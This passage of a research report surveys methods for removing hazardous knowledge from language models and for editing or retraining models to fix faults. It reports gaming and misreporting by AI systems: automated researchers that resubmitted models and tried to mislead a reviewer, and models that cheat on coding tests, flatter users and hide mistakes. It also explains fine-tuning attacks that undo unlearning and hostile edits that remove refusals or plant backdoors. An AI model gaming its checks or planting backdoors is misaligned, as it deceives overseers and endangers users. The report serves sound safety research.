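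The model then trains on an unlabelled example on the same topic. Both weights can change, but the prediction is already correct, so the gradient is zero and a stays at 2. Deleting b then returns the prediction to 2. If developers had filtered out the labelled examples instead, the unlabelled one would have pushed a towards 10, and they would have had nothing to delete.

In a real network the absorption is incomplete. Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its knowledge of Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the ordinary weights. The gradients also support the absorption explanation,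 since unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the others.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Real topics overlap more than English and Spanish do, so Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled each article with a single subject, so an article labeled as medicine could still teach the model some biology.

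The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table expresses each model's loss on a subject as a computation penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less computation, and a negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

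| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. It lost about 5% in general knowledge, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they were trained with the same total computation on less varied text.

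In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. A model unlearned with RMU after training needed 13 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for both SGTM and the strict filter. The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker trying to undo SGTM or the strict filter would have needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the corpus held.

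SGTM's model took slightly longer to relearn than the weakly filtered one, but this may be because it was slightly worse in general, and a worse model may relearn more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with less-trained filtered models that matched its general ability, it took about as long as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed. SGTM therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering does, and its advantages are that it keeps more neighbouring knowledge and tolerates labelling errors.

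### Whether the result holds for larger models

Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. A 254-million-parameter model is too small to answer WMDP's questions, so the Wikipedia experiment measures how well a model predicts biology text, not whether it can do anything dangerous. Biology also made up a larger share of the training data than hazardous knowledge would in practice. Leakage fell as models grew, but they tested this only between 8 million and 64 million parameters.

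In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), on models with up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small removable MLP to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time, which lets developers trade cleaner removal for better learning.

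One GRAM model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Developers could switch on any combination of modules, whereas filtering would need a separate training run for each combination. For the five versions in the experiment, GRAM needed a fifth as much training as filtering. GRAM would suit the proposal to give virologists a fuller model than the public gets. Standard SGTM is less suitable, because its Wikipedia model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the deletion. A looser setting reduced that penalty to 30%, but also reduced the penalty after deletion to 88%.

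GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. This is better evidence for large models than SGTM's experiments provide, though frontier models are far larger than 5 billion parameters. The relearning test used only about 500,000 tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect more training to partly restore the removed abilities, as it would in a filtered model.

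### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A filtered model can still learn about a subject from passages the filter missed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents to counteract this. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical 20% of a web corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed documents.

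Gradient ascent did only limited damage to other abilities here, possibly because ordinary training between the ascent steps kept supporting useful predictions. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed, a research database, each model then needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER |
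|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times to 20 times. However, the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the results aren't perfectly comparable. At that size, general loss was only 0.01 higher than in an unfiltered model. Performance on biology worsened more, as expected given its overlap with medicine.

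The 20-fold ratio overstates the protection. Two million tokens is roughly the length of a few hundred research papers, and about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. In Glarou and Jaggi's attacks, every model reached the unfiltered model's loss. It is also unclear why DETER works. The suppression may have removed medical knowledge that the filter missed, or left the network in a state from which medicine is harder to learn.

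The experiments again show that testing a model before relearning can be misleading. Optimisers, which use gradients to update weights, keep running averages of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model looked far worse at medicine, but almost all the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping separate averages gave similar or better resistance to relearning and preserved much more of the model's biology knowledge.

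### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All these methods require developers to pretrain a new model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published in October, adapt the idea to models that already exist. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX works as follows:

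1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses much more than general text does.
2. Copy them as new experts, and weaken the originals by scaling down their weights.
3. Train the model further. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
4. Delete the new experts, then apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

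The researchers tested REX on three open models with 26 to 35 billion parameters or a similar design. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
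| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5's score only from 32.4% to 42.8%. But this result depends on the developer fine-tuning the complete model and then deleting the experts, which are missing from the version the public can download. When the researchers fine-tuned a model that had already lost them, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly the score after deletion without RMU. The same happened with Intern-S2. In both models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU and left only the effect of the deletion.

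That remaining effect is real but partial. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 left its score at about 79%, so the new experts did hold hazardous knowledge. But most of the knowledge was elsewhere, including in attention layers that REX doesn't train, and deleting the new experts removed only about a third of Qwen3.5's accuracy above guessing. The public versions resisted fine-tuning better on cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 rose from 28.2% to 35.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original.

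The researchers had removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so the biology scores measure accidental recovery of knowledge, not the effect of a relearning attack. An attacker who trained on biology would probably recover more.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Main cost | Dangerous text that the labels miss | Resistance to relearning | When developers choose the subject |
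|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Harmless text lost along with the dangerous | The model learns from it normally | 85 to 92 million tokens on Wikipedia biology | Before pretraining |
| SGTM | 5% to 6% of training computation | Reserved weights absorb most of it | 92 million tokens in the same test | Before pretraining |
| DETER | Filtering's costs, extra training steps and some related knowledge | Suppression may counteract some of it | 20 times as many tokens as filtering in its largest model | Before or during pretraining |
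| REX | Further training and some related knowledge | Not tested | No relearning attack tested | After pretraining |
| RMU | A short training run | Not tested in these experiments | 13 million tokens on Wikipedia biology | After pretraining |

Token counts are comparable only within one study. Models trained on filtered data needed at least 85 million tokens to match the reference model in the Wikipedia test but only 0.10 million in the largest DETER experiment, mainly because the reference models differed. Shilov and colleagues' reference model was trained on a large amount of Wikipedia biology, so matching it required learning much of the same material. Glarou and Jaggi's was trained on web pages, and a model that starts training on PubMed papers can probably match it quickly just by learning how such papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that let each attack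 succeed fastest. No study has yet tested SGTM, DETER and REX against the same attack.

Filtering is the simplest choice when the labels are good and developers can do without the harmless text it removes. SGTM and GRAM make more sense when dangerous passages are scattered through useful documents, or when some customers need the restricted knowledge. The extra compute they require may still deter developers, since 5% of a frontier training run is expensive.

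The harder constraint is that developers must choose the subject in advance. They can anticipate that knowledge about pathogens will be dangerous and collect examples of it. But filtering and SGTM can help only with the next model if developers discover an unexpected danger after pretraining. REX can still be applied to the current model, but it too needs text that represents the knowledge to be removed.

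## Would robust model editing change the picture?

Developers who filter or confine knowledge during training have to choose in advance which knowledge to target. If they could reliably edit a finished model, they could wait until an audit found a fault and then correct it. No editing method is good enough for this yet, and even a much better one would depend on how well developers understood the fault.

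### Four conditions and five premises

A robust edit would meet four conditions:

- Coverage: it takes effect wherever it should, including in new wordings, other languages and long tasks.
- Precision: it changes nothing else.
- Durability: it survives arguments, jailbreaks and further training.
- Checkability: developers can confirm that it meets the other conditions.

Existing methods meet some of these conditions but not others. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) gives plausible facts good coverage and makes them hold up in debate, but it is imprecise. Selective gradient masking makes knowledge hard to relearn, but only if developers reserved weights for that knowledge before pretraining.

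The argument that a robust editor would make models safer has five premises:

1. The fault depends on something in the model that developers can change.
2. They can specify the change they want.
3. An editor can make that change.
4. The change lasts.
5. They can verify that it worked.

Developers could repair the source of a fault that an audit finds, but only if all five are true of that fault. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold for about a third of faults (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

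### Facts, skills and goals

Developers could in principle remove any given fault in a model by changing its weights, but this helps only if they can make the right changes without retraining most of the model. Anwar and colleagues point out that model editing, activation steering and related methods rely on attributing a capability to a few components that developers can change. Developers usually find those components with interpretability tools, which are not yet robust or scalable.

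ROME could change a model's short answer to a factual question, such as where the Space Needle is, by altering one layer. A skill such as finding security flaws is harder to isolate. The model has to read code, work out what it does and think of unusual inputs, and it needs the same abilities to fix the flaws. An edit that removed this skill would probably damage useful ones too.

A goal may not exist as a separate part of the model. If a model flatters users, hides its mistakes and cheats on coding tests, all three behaviors might come from a single aim, such as getting high ratings, and changing that aim might correct them all at once. But training might instead have produced three independent habits, each of which would need its own edit.

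The model in Anthropic's auditing game had something like a single aim, which researchers had planted. Faults that arise naturally can be harder to trace to one source. When Anthropic assessed the misalignment behind cybersecurity incidents involving its models in September 2026, it could not identify a single root cause.

### Retargeting a model's search

The most ambitious proposal for editing a goal comes from Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It assumes that a capable AI system contains a general search process, which takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. A satellite navigation system works like this, since a driver can enter a new destination without changing the route-finding software. Wentworth's proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps:

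1. Find the system's internal concept of what it should aim for, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that this concept becomes its goal.

Robust model editing would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a model learns a different aim from the one its developers trained it towards. Developers would still have to choose a good aim, and the model would need to have a concept close to the one they wanted.

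Wentworth expects developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed. He also doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. But he argues that if his assumptions are false, many rival proposals would fail too, and the system might not be very dangerous.

One commenter on the post doubted that capable models would work this way. Search takes a lot of computation, and training favours efficiency, so a model may rely mostly on heuristics, which are shortcuts suited to particular tasks. If it considers only ten plans and picks the best, its behaviour depends mainly on which ten it came up with, and a new goal might not change those. The commenter added that retargeting, unlike other alignment methods, can't make any use of weak interpretability tools.

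Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would no longer help. By the same reasoning, a model retargeted towards human values might understand them but pursue them badly, and lose out to models with heuristics suited to their goals.

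Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. People also switch between very different tasks. One person he describes had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad before Christmas and moderate online debates. Developers would only need to change the top-level goal, because the search process would set its own subgoals.

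The first critic accepted that such a system was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but expected real systems to be more closely adapted to their training tasks. Both sides argued from how algorithms work, not from experiments on trained networks. Without evidence that capable models contain such a search process, developers have much better reason to think they can edit a model's facts than its goals.

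### What else has to change

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues question whether developers can say what a correct edit would do. Changing a model's belief is a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution. The paper describes 12 open problems with revising beliefs in language models.

A new fact often doesn't settle what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. More radical edits have consequences that nobody can list. For example, if the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

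How a model should respond to new information also depends on its other beliefs, as the raven paradox shows. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The apple proves the claim if it is the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far was black, but it is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain unseen. Testers therefore can't tell whether an edit has changed a model's beliefs sensibly unless they know what else it believes.

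Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the correct reaction can be calculated. Using Wikidata, a database of facts, they generated 204 million tokens of sentences about people, places and other things. They made some facts depend on others, such as a person's occupation on where they studied. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model calculates how probable each statement should be:

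P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of having attended an architecture school, where 70% of graduates become architects, and a 10% chance of having attended a politics school, where 2% do. The chance that she is an architect is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 63.2%. If an edit raises the probability that she attended the politics school to 95%, this chance should fall to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 5.4%.

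The researchers then edited the language model with a light form of fine-tuning. For edits that should also have changed the answer to a second question about the same subject, the table gives the share of answers that agreed with the Bayesian model.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
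| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| A dependent fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits changed the intended fact and left other subjects alone, so they would have passed a simple test of reliability and locality. But they almost never carried over to facts that depended on the edited one. In one example, the model assigned a high probability to the new fact, but not to the same sentence with "is true" added.

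This model was very small and did not appear to have learned what words such as "not" mean, so a larger one might do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. SDF works better with larger models, but someone first has to describe a world in which the fact is true and decide what else is different in it.

Some behaviours may be easier to specify than beliefs, because developers can list examples of what should and should not change. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits, does this for resistance to false suggestions. If a prompt suggests that 26 + 52 equals 75, the edited model should disagree and still give the right sum. Control prompts contain correct suggestions, neutral questions and corrections of earlier mistakes, so a model that always disagrees will fail.

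Dangerous knowledge is harder to define. Researchers can use the same laboratory protocol for harmless or harmful work, and a user can split a harmful task into steps that look harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls defining such boundaries an ongoing challenge.

An edit can still be useful without a perfect specification. Models hold inconsistent beliefs before anyone edits them, and Hase and colleagues point out that even a rational agent shouldn't spend all its effort making its beliefs coherent. For a safety repair, developers mainly need to specify the consequences that could cause harm.

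### Making the change

Current model editors are far from able to make every change that developers can specify. Edits to facts often take effect regardless of the rest of the sentence, and edits to behaviour often affect other traits.

Hase and colleagues suggest why better results may need a different kind of method. Models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, and nothing in that training requires them to revise old beliefs when new information arrives. A few training steps that make one sentence more probable are therefore unlikely to revise related beliefs in an orderly way. Models do sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from noisy ones during fine-tuning, which suggests that they have partly learned to weigh evidence. A future editing method might use this ability.

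Benchmarks may also overstate how well existing editing methods would repair real errors. Most test whether a method can replace a true answer with a false one, but earlier research cited by Hase and colleagues found that introducing a false belief is easier than correcting one.

### Why a change may not last

Further training often undoes edits, even if nobody intends it to. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited facts in three models, including Llama 2, and then fine-tuned them on unrelated commonsense data. Fine-tuning made the edits less successful in all but a few cases. In one exception, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits rose by 3.37 percentage points because some edits that had failed started to work.

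AlphaEdit avoids disturbing old facts by writing new ones in directions that the old facts barely use. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* suggests that this makes the edits easier to lose, because later training can overwrite those directions without affecting what the model already knew.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests protecting an edit by freezing the layers that contain it. Freezing limits what the model can learn afterwards, and the paper tested it only for single edits. The paper also recommends testing edits both immediately after they are made and again after fine-tuning.

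Deliberate tampering is harder to resist. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods survive only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that training against a wider variety of attacks, or starting during pretraining, might help. It also warns that methods applied after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

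Even if an edit survived any amount of fine-tuning, a capable model might be able to work out the deleted information again. For example, a model that can add can still find 26 + 52 after developers delete the answer. To prevent this, they would have to remove its ability to add, along with many other useful abilities. A stranger's birthday, by contrast, doesn't follow from anything else the model knows. Dangerous knowledge is probably somewhere in between, since part of a procedure for making a pathogen may follow from general biology. The better a model reasons, the more it can reconstruct, so developers would have to remove more useful knowledge to stop it from reconstructing the dangerous part.

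Like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, a perfectly edited model could still use dangerous information that it looked up or received in a prompt, so developers would have to restrict what it reads or screen what it writes.

Reinforcement learning could also bring back a goal that an edit has removed. If training keeps rewarding a model for satisfying a flawed grader, the model may learn to seek the grader's approval again, so developers would have to fix the training environment as well. Anthropic's assessment of the cybersecurity incidents found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and suggests that updated training environments were responsible.

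### Checking a repair

Checking a repair should be easier for auditors than finding a fault, because they know what to look for and can compare the model before and after the edit. Precision is much harder to check than coverage, because an edit could have changed any of the model's other behaviours.

Tests can also mislead about the edited belief itself. A model can express 80% confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* either by giving the title a probability of 80% or by always giving the title and adding that it is 80% sure. If developers try to raise its confidence to 95% by changing only the title's probability, a test of that probability will show success, even though the model may still say it is 80% sure. Hase and colleagues say it isn't known whether the probability or the stated confidence better represents what a model believes.

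When an edit doesn't carry over to related questions, developers may not be able to tell why. The editor may have failed, or the model may be poor at keeping its beliefs consistent. Or the model may imitate different authors in different contexts, and the edit may have changed its predictions for only some of them.

### A perfect editor with a poor auditor

Even if developers could make any edit they specified, they could use it to repair only the faults that their audits found. The share of faults repaired is the share that audits find multiplied by the share of those that edits fix. If an audit finds 22% of faults, about the average on the hardest AuditBench models, and editing fixes half of those, 11% of all faults are repaired. Perfect editing would raise this to 22%, while perfect auditing with the original editing method would raise it to 50%.

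Model editing could not have prevented Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, for example, because the company had not identified the problem beforehand and so could not have specified what to edit. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing did not warn it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution.

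A precise editor could do worse than retraining when auditors have found only part of the problem. In the game with the hidden aim, an introspection tool revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but not the aim behind them. An editor used to remove those 16 would leave the other 36 intact. Training the model to stop the 16 might also reduce some of the others, because training often generalises.

Robust model editing could, however, improve auditing. Developers who suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested could do so without disturbing anything else in the model. They could also insert a fault without the accidental damage that makes today's model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) unrealistic. Counting how often auditors found the fault would then give a much better estimate of their detection rate.

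### A perfect auditor with no editor

Now suppose that auditors found every fault and raised no false alarms, but nobody could edit a model. Developers could still restrict a faulty model's use, cancel its release or keep retraining it until a version passed. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of removing the fault without adding another, 11 attempts would give them a better than 90% chance of success.

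Unlike an ordinary detector, a perfect auditor would miss nothing, so developers could safely use it as often as they liked. The total work would depend on how much retraining each attempt needed. If no attempt succeeded, they would at least know not to deploy the model.

A perfect auditor would therefore do more than a perfect editor to keep unknown faults from reaching users. An editor would matter more for knowledge that is both useful and dangerous, where retraining might never separate the useful part from the dangerous part.

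### A perfect editor in hostile hands

Someone who stole or downloaded a model could use a perfect editor to remove its refusals, restore its dangerous knowledge or plant a backdoor. The properties that make an edit a good repair would also make a backdoor very effective. It would work on every intended trigger, survive the next owner's training and change nothing else, so few tests would reveal it.

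Hase and colleagues describe a related conflict. Developers want a model to accept any correction from a trusted source but to resist edits that restore unwanted knowledge or remove its safeguards. Current tests don't separate the two cases. An edit has the same effect on the weights whoever makes it, so protection would have to come from keeping the weights secret or making hostile edits technically difficult.

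A perfect model editor could make any change, including undoing an earlier edit, so no edit could withstand an attacker with an equally good editor. This matters most for open-weight models, which are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

### Editing on the research agenda

Researchers have disagreed about how important model editing is likely to be. Hase and colleagues call it a necessary research direction, and say that in its most ambitious form it would let developers control a model's moral values and goals as well as its factual beliefs. They contrast their view with that of Pinter and Elhadad, who argued in 2023 that language models are poor places to store editable knowledge and preferred alternatives such as updating documents that a model can look up.

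*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) gives editing a smaller role. It describes editing and unlearning as lightweight adjustments to a model's information and focuses on using editing to resolve conflicts in its knowledge.

The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, gave targeted model editing its own heading. It suggested that editing might correct tendencies such as hallucination and sycophancy, and might be more efficient and generalise better than fine-tuning. But it said the tools of the time had limited effectiveness and were hard to justify over the alternatives, and it called for more scalable and effective ones.

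The 2026 edition has no such heading in its section on building AI systems. It mentions editing as a possible use of interpretability, and says researchers still need to find out whether newer interpretability techniques offer a practical advantage over existing approaches. For open-weight models, it calls training data curation the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. The report now gives editing less prominence than training data, but does not explain the change.

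### Targeted retraining by automated researchers

Developers may not need model editing if they can correct known faults with a short, targeted training run. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak. A larger study followed in August.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures, one at a time, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five separate automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

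In each attempt, an automated researcher proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A separate monitor checked the code, and the method then had about 30 minutes to train the model on one GPU. The researchers could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data. They received a score on each of three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

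A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This discouraged methods that corrected a fault in only one setting.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring methods beat the original model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all comparisons using Petri, the automated auditing tool. When the researchers optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests mattered.

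Most methods trained the model on modified versions of its own outputs. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation. Nobody had to find where the model stored the fault, so targeted retraining doesn't depend on interpretability in the way that many editing methods do. However, the methods for jailbreaks combined fine-tuning with an edit to the direction that controls refusal, so retraining and editing aren't sharply separate.

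Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method closed more of the gap than the humans' ideas did. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favored the automated researchers, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

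In a further test, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. It also passed checks for whether it made the model refuse many more harmless requests or become more aware of tests.

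The repairs in the main experiment were less precise than the headline result suggests. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed the study's check on general ability because it used small samples and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Accuracy on maths problems also fell by 10 points in the model trained not to hack its rewards.

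Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it is unknown how long they would last. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. Most of these involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and some involved trying to mislead the reviewer. None became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined automated researcher could manipulate its tests.

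The study weakens the case for waiting for a robust editor to fix faults that developers can measure well. It helps much less with faults that are new, rare or visible only over days of work, because an automated researcher needs a benchmark to improve on. An editor would have the same limitation, since developers can't specify a repair for a fault they haven't found.
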